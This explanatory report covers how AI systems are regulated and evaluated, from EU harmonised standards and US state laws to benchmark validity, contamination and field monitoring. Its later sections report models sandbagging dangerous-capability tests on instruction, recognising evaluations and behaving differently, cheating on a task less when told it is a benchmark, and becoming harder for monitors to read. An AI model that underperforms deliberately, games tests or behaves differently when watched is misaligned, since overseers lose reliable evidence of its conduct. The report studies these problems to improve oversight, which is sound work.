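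StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* notes that the accuracy standard will not be specific to any sector. The standard will have to suit exam monitoring, credit scoring and many other uses, so it is unlikely to set a pass mark for any of them.

Another draft, prEN 18281, comes closer to setting a metric. It covers evaluation methods for computer vision, and iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, links its key metrics to the international specification ISO/IEC TS 4213, which explains how to calculate measures such as precision, recall and F1. The AI Act therefore leads to formulas that the exam company could use, but not to a limit on how many false accusations it may make. The draft ISO/IEC standard on testing neural networks similarly leaves robustness thresholds to each organisation. Cybersecurity has a separate European draft, prEN 18282.

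Only one harmonised standard for the AI Act was in place by October 2026. On 19 October, the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión*. EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a standard for setting up and maintaining a quality management system. The standard could help the exam company show that it has a procedure for choosing its metric, but not that the software is accurate.

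### Late standards and new dates

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, then moved it to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the earlier consultation went well. They would then leave comments from the consultation for the next version, so the first could gain legal effect with known objections unresolved.

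The EU also moved its own deadlines, partly because the standards were missing. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the change, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 June 2026. The current dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for uses on the Act's own high-risk list, such as exam monitoring, hiring and credit scoring. The original date was August 2026.
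- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The original date was August 2027.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone demands she considers excessive. The delay does spare companies from complying before the standards exist, but only if the standards arrive in time. If the new accuracy project took the three years that ISO and IEC usually need, it would finish in August 2029, a year after the last deadline. CEN and CENELEC may well be faster.

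Outsiders have also found it hard to see who is writing the rules. One complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the joint AI committee and for the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), of 27 November, called for more openness. The complaint has force because a harmonised standard, unlike an ordinary voluntary document, changes who has to prove what.

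### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. According to a European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not requested standards for these models by October 2026. Providers can instead sign a Code of Practice, which experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is a practical way to demonstrate compliance, but it brings no presumption of conformity.

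The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, those the Act describes as having systemic risk. Signatories promise to evaluate each systemic risk before release, using methods that are at least state of the art. The evaluations should be rigorous enough for others to reproduce, and testers should make a serious effort to draw out everything the model can do.

Signatories also promise to bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A provider can do without them if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. The second exception is realistic while good evaluators are scarce, but a provider could make them scarcer by offering low fees or poor access.

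The Code leaves each provider to set the level of risk that is acceptable. The provider defines its own risk tiers, explains them and decides whether its model falls within them. The Commission can question that decision and, since August 2026, can fine providers that break the Act.

The Code separates four jobs within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The manager who wants to release a model is therefore not the only person checking it, although everyone involved still works for the provider. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the four jobs, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist.

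### Three state laws and a White House accord

In the United States, three states have passed laws on the most advanced developers, and the largest companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House:

| Instrument | Who must test or audit | Against what criteria | Who sets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer | Its published safety framework | The developer, on topics that the law lists |
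| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | Its published safety framework | The developer, on topics that the law lists |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The developer, and from 2028 an independent auditor every year | The law and the developer's framework | The legislature and the developer |
| White House accord, signed 29 September 2026 | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator | Whether the company's controls work | The companies |

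SB 53 requires large developers to write and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to hire any. If a developer's framework promises to test whether its models can help with biological weapons and the developer doesn't run the tests, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

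SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the final text also dropped a provision letting the attorney general write further rules. The state's technology department can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, because that version barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York has since brought its law much closer to California's SB 53. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the New York law requires developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

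Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Transparency Coalition, which supports such audits, says the law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. An auditor could catch a developer that breaks its promises, but may have to report that a developer kept its promises even if they were weak.

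Other states are working on rules for AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition reports that California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene groups that will set standards for auditors, while AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and bans unregistered firms from auditing AI. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system.

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord, along with OpenAI's president and xAI's Elon Musk. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models in training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards.

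The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start". But a plaintiff could still cite it in court as evidence of what careful developers do, because six leading companies have agreed in writing that an outside auditor should check their safety controls.

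### Federal tests and pending bills

The federal government has one testing scheme of its own. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a classified benchmark that measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. If a participating developer's model crosses a classified threshold, the government asks for access to it for up to 30 days before the model's first release to trusted partners.

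The director of the National Security Agency, rather than a developer, sets this threshold and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the government can examine the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the standards while the agencies keep the final decision. This would preserve secrecy, which is reasonable for a test of hacking skills, and still give the agency a second opinion.

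Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three pending proposals, each of which would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

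Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) also calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It recommends that governments build on the standards and practices already emerging in industry, while keeping authority over the requirements. If Congress took this advice, informal tests could become legal requirements, and whoever wrote them would have an early advantage.

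### Procurement, customer contracts and insurance

A buyer can impose a requirement without any of these laws, and the largest buyer is often a government. In July 2025, President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* required agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor must pay the cost of removing the system. Vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as their instructions to the model or their own evaluations. But the order includes no test of neutrality, so a vendor could lose a large contract over a principle that nobody has agreed how to measure.

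Private customers can do the same on a smaller scale. Microsoft asks some suppliers of AI systems for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate under its supplier security and privacy programme. A requirement like this can affect many suppliers, including some in countries with no AI law.

A contract can be much more precise than a statute because it concerns one product and one use. A university buying the exam software could require at least 70% of flags to be correct in a test on its own recordings, with a refund if the software falls short. Students take no part in that negotiation, so the university has to look after their interests.

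Insurers have a financial interest in tests that predict losses. A product with a 2% yearly chance of a $1 million claim has an expected cost of $20,000 a year, while one with a 1% chance has an expected cost of $10,000. If a test can distinguish the two, the insurer can charge a lower premium for the safer product. The company that issues AIUC-1 certification also sells insurance for AI agents.

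In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses from faulty AI tools. The Financial Times reported Armilla's example of a chatbot whose rate of correct information falls from 95% to 85%. The policy could pay out because performance had fallen below its initial level. A chatbot that was right 85% of the time from the start would presumably not qualify, so the first test sets the level of performance that the policy insures.

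Insurance is unlikely to replace regulation. Insurers have few past claims to help them learn which tests work, and they have little reason to consider harm to people who never sue, since they don't have to pay for it. Some would also rather not cover the risk, and since January 2026, standard policy wording from the US firm Verisk has let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

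### Trust but verify

Laws like SB 53 deliberately let developers choose their tests. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the fullest defence of this approach. It takes the name "trust but verify" from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). If policymakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets developers, who have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence. The government can then check their claims and use what it learns to write better rules.

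This is a good argument in a law's first few years, because tests written into a statute can soon go out of date. Detailed rules can also leave gaps. New York City's hiring law, for example, fixes a formula but leaves out age and disability.

Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, makes a related case for standards that vary by industry and come from flexible processes with many participants. He also wants them to state an acceptable level of risk, measured against real alternatives rather than zero risk. For the exam software, the fair comparison would be with human invigilators, who also accuse innocent students. If someone measured how often invigilators do this, the company would have a threshold it could defend.

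"Trust but verify" is weak because it checks developers only against what they promised. Suppose one developer promises to repeat its safety tests after every update and misses one round, while another promises to test once a year and does so. Only the first has broken its framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise both to promise less.

Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this. Customers and journalists can compare the two, and a court could find the second developer negligent under the rule in *The T.J. Hooper* even though it kept its promise. This protection disappears if a safe harbour shields any developer that follows its own framework, so a legislature that offers one should tie it to criteria the developer didn't write.

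Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step and that California still needs stronger evaluators and better information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI, though its argument can be judged independently of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further and let agencies set formal standards, including minimum safety measures. Such minimums would do little if companies wrote their own test questions, as they do under China's filing rules.

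The auditor standards California is preparing under SB 813 could address part of the problem by requiring auditors to judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, as well as whether the developer followed it. An auditor would then have grounds to criticise a developer that tests only once a year, even if it never missed a scheduled test.

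## When a good score does not mean a good system

A developer can run every test it promised, score well on all of them and still sell a system that works badly. Suppose a pharmacy chain buys an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. The assistant got 92% of the answers right on a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. That score could mislead the pharmacy in four ways:

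- The questions may measure something other than safe advice, such as skill at multiple-choice exams.
- The developer may have raised the score without improving the advice, for instance by training the model on the test questions.
- The model may recognise the test and behave differently with customers.
- Customers may do things that the test left out, such as misspelling a drug's name or mentioning an allergy only at the end.

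Each problem needs its own remedy, and the remedies can conflict. Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good.

### Tests that measure something else

The review of 445 language-model benchmarks that Branford and Kraft cite is *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and narrowed them to 2,189 with a keyword search. A language model helped cut these to 522. Then 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered the same 21 questions about each.

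Of these papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark measured, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so a buyer often can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

More than a quarter of the benchmarks took at least some questions from readily available material, which can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, maths exams that ban calculators use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on their questions doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers. Strict rules about answer format can also distort a score. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives the example of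 a model that solves a logic puzzle but loses the mark for giving the answer in the wrong format.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- Define the thing you want to measure, including what you leave out.
- Separate it from other skills, such as following a format.
- Choose questions that represent the whole task.
- Explain the limits of any data you reuse.
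- Check whether models have already seen the questions.
- Report uncertainty when you compare models.
- Study the mistakes that models make.
- Justify the claim that the benchmark is valid.

They apply this list to GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and find the score generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They are less comfortable treating it as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

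The review's exact percentages are less certain than they look. Only 46 of the papers had two reviewers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without academic review, some of which buyers are likely to see.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers a wider range of faults. It sorts the criticisms in about 100 studies into nine groups. Besides weak validity, these are poor documentation of data, neglect of cultural context, a narrow focus on English text, commercial pressure, gaming, benchmarks that become popular by accident, tests that become too easy for models, and risks that nobody thought to test for.

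The review by Eriksson and colleagues describes a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was actually recognising the drain that doctors insert to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. A hospital would need the classifier for patients who hadn't been treated yet, and the test score was almost no guide to how well it would work for them. Because the review covers only papers that criticise benchmarks, it is a good guide to what can go wrong but can't show how often it does.

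### Safety scores that track general ability

A safety benchmark can also turn out to measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for many of the safety benchmarks then in use. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score that combined its results on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths. They then compared how the models ranked on that score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

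| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| BBQ, questions without a clue | Reliance on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

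For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. A developer could therefore train a larger model, get a higher ETHICS score and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

A score can be accurate even if it correlates highly with general capability. If a more capable assistant repeats fewer myths about antibiotics, the pharmacy's customers are better off. But the score adds little to what the pharmacy could learn from a general test, and it is no reason to credit the developer's safety work. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that marked answers at random would have a correlation near zero.

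Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, updated and broadened this work with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, though they dropped eight of the benchmarks from the main analysis. They reasoned that two tests of the same concept should rank models in a similar order. Tests of the same capability mostly did, but so did tests of supposedly different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Safety tests with the same label often agreed only weakly.

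BBQ tests models for stereotyping, but its scores may also reflect reasoning ability. When Desai and colleagues ranked models by BBQ accuracy, the order resembled the order on reasoning tests more than the order on other bias tests. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so a buyer could mistake better reasoning for less bias.

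Benchmarks that shared a scoring format also tended to rank models alike. In one analysis, sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as testing the same concept. Tests that used a language model as the judge formed a separate group.

Some safety tests behaved as their labels suggest. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which is the trade-off that over-refusal tests are designed to measure. Weak agreement between two bias tests doesn't prove that either is bad, because a model can treat men and women alike and still be unfair to older people.

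A validity argument remedies this kind of failure by setting out each step from the questions to the conclusion. The pharmacy's supplier might show that the questions cover the most common and most dangerous requests, that pharmacists agree on the answers, and that models with higher scores also give fewer dangerous replies in long conversations. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so a developer can run a new benchmark on some of the same models and see which existing tests it resembles.

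Comparing tests can show that their results conflict, but not which result is right. If every test of medical advice omits drug interactions, the results may agree even though all the tests miss the same danger. The supplier eventually needs evidence from outside the tests, such as what happened to customers who followed the advice.

### Scores that developers optimise

Even a valid test can lose its value once people have a reason to beat it. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this problem in monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* (2026), compare the problem to schools teaching to the test instead of teaching students to think.

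In AI, the best-known form of this is contamination, in which the test questions are in a model's training data. Eriksson and colleagues describe a case from 2023, when Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved problems rated easy if they had appeared before 5 September 2021, but solved none of the easy problems that appeared later. This suggests that the model had memorised the earlier answers, because a real ability to program would not depend on when a problem appeared.

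Most cases are less obvious. Suppose an assistant can answer 60% of new questions about medicines, but a fifth of the test questions were in its training data and it remembers all of those answers. Its score will be:

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

A buyer cannot see those extra eight points. Contamination can be accidental, since developers train models on huge amounts of web text. According to Gasser and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed that several benchmarks had got into GPT-4's training data by mistake. But disclosure is uncommon. In an October 2024 study that Eriksson and colleagues cite, the developers of only nine of 30 models had reported how far their training data overlapped with the tests.

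A developer can also inflate a score without any leak. Suppose it builds 20 versions of a model that would each get 80% right in the long run, tests them all on the same 500 questions and keeps the one with the highest score. If luck affects each version separately, that score will be about 83% on average. Bean and colleagues warn that researchers across a field can do the same over several years by keeping the methods that happen to suit a popular benchmark.

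Selective reporting works similarly, but the developer chooses among tests or settings instead of models. Outsiders often can't check for this. Eriksson and colleagues cite a review of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks, only four of which came with the code needed to repeat the published results.

On tests of dangerous abilities, developers may be tempted to seek low rather than high scores, because a low score can spare them extra safeguards. Researchers have shown that they could instruct GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on such tests while performing normally on harmless ones, which is called sandbagging. The experiment does not show that any developer has done this to avoid regulation.

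Running a test doesn't normally change a model. Somebody has to decide to train on the results or select versions by their scores. Gasser and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they argue that AI is especially prone to Goodhart's law because models adapt directly to evaluations. A developer can guard against this adaptation by keeping some tests away from the people who train its models.

### Hidden and rotating questions

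The obvious remedy is to hide the questions, as MLCommons does with its official AILuminate prompts, and to replace them regularly. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why this gets harder as models improve. In their model, the usefulness of a question for telling leading AI systems apart is:

usefulness = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is highest when a question is about as hard as the best systems can manage, and it falls as questions get easier or harder. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, is useless for ranking them. Exposure runs from 0 for a secret question to 1 for one that developers have fully prepared for.

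Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. The leading models all answer 700 correctly and all fail another 100, and 100 of the remaining 200 have leaked. That leaves only 100 questions for a fair comparison. If one model beats another by 20 points on those, their overall scores differ by only two points, which a buyer might dismiss as noise.

Esposito and Zhang assume that harder questions need scarcer experts, so the cost of replacing worn-out questions rises faster and faster. They also expect private companies to spend too little on good tests, because much of the benefit goes to others. They propose a protected pool of questions with independent governance, public funding, and public rules about who writes the questions, how they are checked and when they expire. The assumption about cost is plausible for medicine or law. It may be less true where a computer can check the answer, because AI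 systems could then help write the questions.

Keeping test questions secret also has drawbacks. Researchers could find the errors in MMLU's answer key because its questions were public, but an error in a hidden test might go unnoticed for years. When the questions change every year, a rise in scores may just mean that the new ones are easier, unless the testers repeat some old questions for comparison.

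A hidden test also solves only part of the problem. If the pharmacy's supplier can't see the questions but knows they are multiple choice, it can still train its model to be good at multiple choice.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran during the test. US regulators found out in 2015. Gasser and colleagues point out that an AI developer could build the same trick into a model, but that a model might also learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

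Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is now common among leading models. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, attributes the finding to the laboratory Neo Research.

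Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how agents reacted to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test and telling it an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

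The pharmacy's assistant could make the same kind of mistake. If it assumes a scenario is testing how quickly it can complete an order, it could ignore a drug interaction warning that it might take more seriously with a real customer.

The comparison between tests and real use is hard to interpret on its own, because the situations in real use may have been easier. The experiment with stated purposes is stronger evidence, because the researchers changed what they told the agent and measured the effect.

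A smaller experiment found a change in the more worrying direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempted Anthropic's models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

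This work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The result also fits Hsu and Arnesen's better than it first seems to, because the added line told the model both that the task was a benchmark and roughly what it measured.

Evaluation awareness weakens the step from a test result to a prediction about use. Suppose a model ignores safety warnings 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of test scenarios but only 5% of real conversations, the failure rates are:

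- In the test: 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 20% = 3.8%
- In use: 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 20% = 19.1%

More test scenarios of the same kind would only make the tester more confident in the wrong number. A result with no failures can mislead in the same way. By the 3/n bound, 1,000 scenarios without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.3%. But if the model recognised 900 of them as tests, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, and the bound rises to about 3%. Even the 3% bound assumes the tester knows which 100 scenarios the model did not recognise, and a model may recognise a test without saying so.

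Testers can respond by making scenarios more realistic and by comparing test results with real use. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between the two directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists simulated deployment, adversarial auditing, and monitoring during training and use. Realism has limits, because no pharmacy will let an agent make a dangerous sale as a test. Testers should also measure how often a model suspects a test during real use. If it is equally suspicious in both settings, its behaviour in tests may carry over fairly well.

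### Whether AI tests can work like crash tests

A test of a model can be valid, uncontaminated and unrecognised by the model, and still provide little evidence about a product that uses it. The pharmacy will add its own instructions, connect the model to its stock records and may install a new version next month, and its customers will word their questions differently from the test. Bean and colleagues found that only 31.2% of benchmark papers compared their test with a more realistic setting.

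Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, think the problem is deep enough that regulators should stop relying on benchmarks. Regulators hope that AI tests will work like crash tests for cars, and the paper argues that they can't:

1. A crash test supports conclusions about other crashes because engineers understand what causes the damage. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand a slower one.
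2. Nobody has a similar understanding of what causes a large neural network's answers.
3. Without it, no benchmark can guarantee how a model will behave after release.

One study showed how fragile safety scores are by putting 160 dangerous requests from AIRBench, a published safety suite, to 11 models in 20 slightly different forms each. The forms differed in details such as capital letters and punctuation, but not in content. Another language model judged the 35,200 replies. For most models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points between forms, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20.

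This is good evidence against trusting a score from a single wording, but weaker evidence against benchmarks in general, because a tester can use all 20 wordings and report the average and the worst result. The gap between the best and worst of 20 scores also emphasises the extremes. When the researchers compared wordings in pairs, typically only about a quarter of the pairs differed significantly. Most of the models were small and all were open, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

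The premise about cars is mostly right, although testers can't predict much about a side crash from a frontal one, so they run both. The premise about neural networks is right for large language models, but some other networks are exceptions. For example, randomized smoothing lets researchers prove that sufficiently small changes to a picture won't alter a classifier's answer, which is close to what engineers can say about a slower crash.

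The last premise is true if "guarantee" means certainty, but regulators often accept less. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how the drugs work, because trials on suitable patients show how often they help and harm. Eriksson and colleagues see no reason why AI could not one day have safety assurances similar to those for drugs, cars and aeroplanes, but add that today's benchmarks alone can't provide them.

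A drug trial is a better comparison for AI than a crash test, but it flatters AI in some ways. A drug stays the same after approval, patients don't try to make it fail, and a pill can't recognise a trial. How far a test result carries over therefore depends on the system:

| System | Basis for applying the test result to use | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with a certificate | A proof that covers every small change to a picture | Larger changes or unfamiliar pictures |
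| Fault detector on one production line | A random sample of products from that line | A new camera, material or product |
| Pharmacy assistant | A sample of real customers' questions | New customers, new medicines or a model update |
| Agent that recognises tests | Evidence that it behaves the same in tests and in use | Any change in what it recognises |

Stanovsky and colleagues propose two tiers of regulation instead of benchmarks. In high-risk areas such as diagnosis, a human expert would have to stay involved, and auditors would examine real outputs. For lower-risk products, such as tools that summarise text, companies would have to give users clear warnings.

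Auditing real outputs is a good idea, but human oversight needs testing too. If an assistant gives dangerous advice in 5% of difficult cases and a pharmacist catches 60% of those errors, dangerous advice still reaches customers in 2% of difficult cases. Someone has to measure the 60%, and it may fall as the pharmacist gets used to the assistant being right. The proposal therefore still requires an evaluation, though testing the model and the pharmacist together is an improvement on testing the model alone.

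### Evidence from actual use

A field study is the most direct way to find out whether the assistant helps customers. The pharmacy could introduce it in 20 randomly chosen branches and compare them with 20 others, counting wrong sales, calls to doctors and complaints. The study would include the effects of hurried customers and distracted staff, which no benchmark covers. But rare harms might not appear in 20 branches, and the supplier may replace the model before the study ends. The pharmacy also needs enough evidence beforehand to be confident that the trial is safe.

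Incident reports can cover many more people. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents and to keep monitoring their products after sale. But the reports include failures without the number of uses. If one supplier reports 12 incidents in two million conversations and another reports three in 100,000, the first has more incidents but only a fifth of the rate. A supplier that makes it hard to complain will also look safer, because fewer of its failures will be reported. Regulators therefore need figures on use, and they should check some conversations that nobody complained about.

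Monitoring after release has received less attention than testing before it. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report which found that even the basic terms and methods for monitoring were immature. The report divides the work into six areas: whether the system functions, how it operates, how people use it, security, compliance and large-scale effects. Gasser and colleagues like this division because a single score would hide the fact that a system was getting more secure but harder to use.

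They also want every major evaluation framework to have a sunset clause, under which it lapses unless someone shows that its measures still track what they should. This would force people to look for warning signs, such as benchmark scores that rise while real results stay the same. It would also create regular work for evaluators, who are already scarce.

Monitoring can fail for the same reasons as a test. If the pharmacy rewards its supplier for fewer customer complaints, the supplier might train the assistant to be charming, which could reduce complaints without making its advice safer. Developers often monitor an AI agent with a second model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Records of what customers bought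 and what happened to them don't depend on a model's reasoning, but they reveal a dangerous answer only after someone has acted on it.
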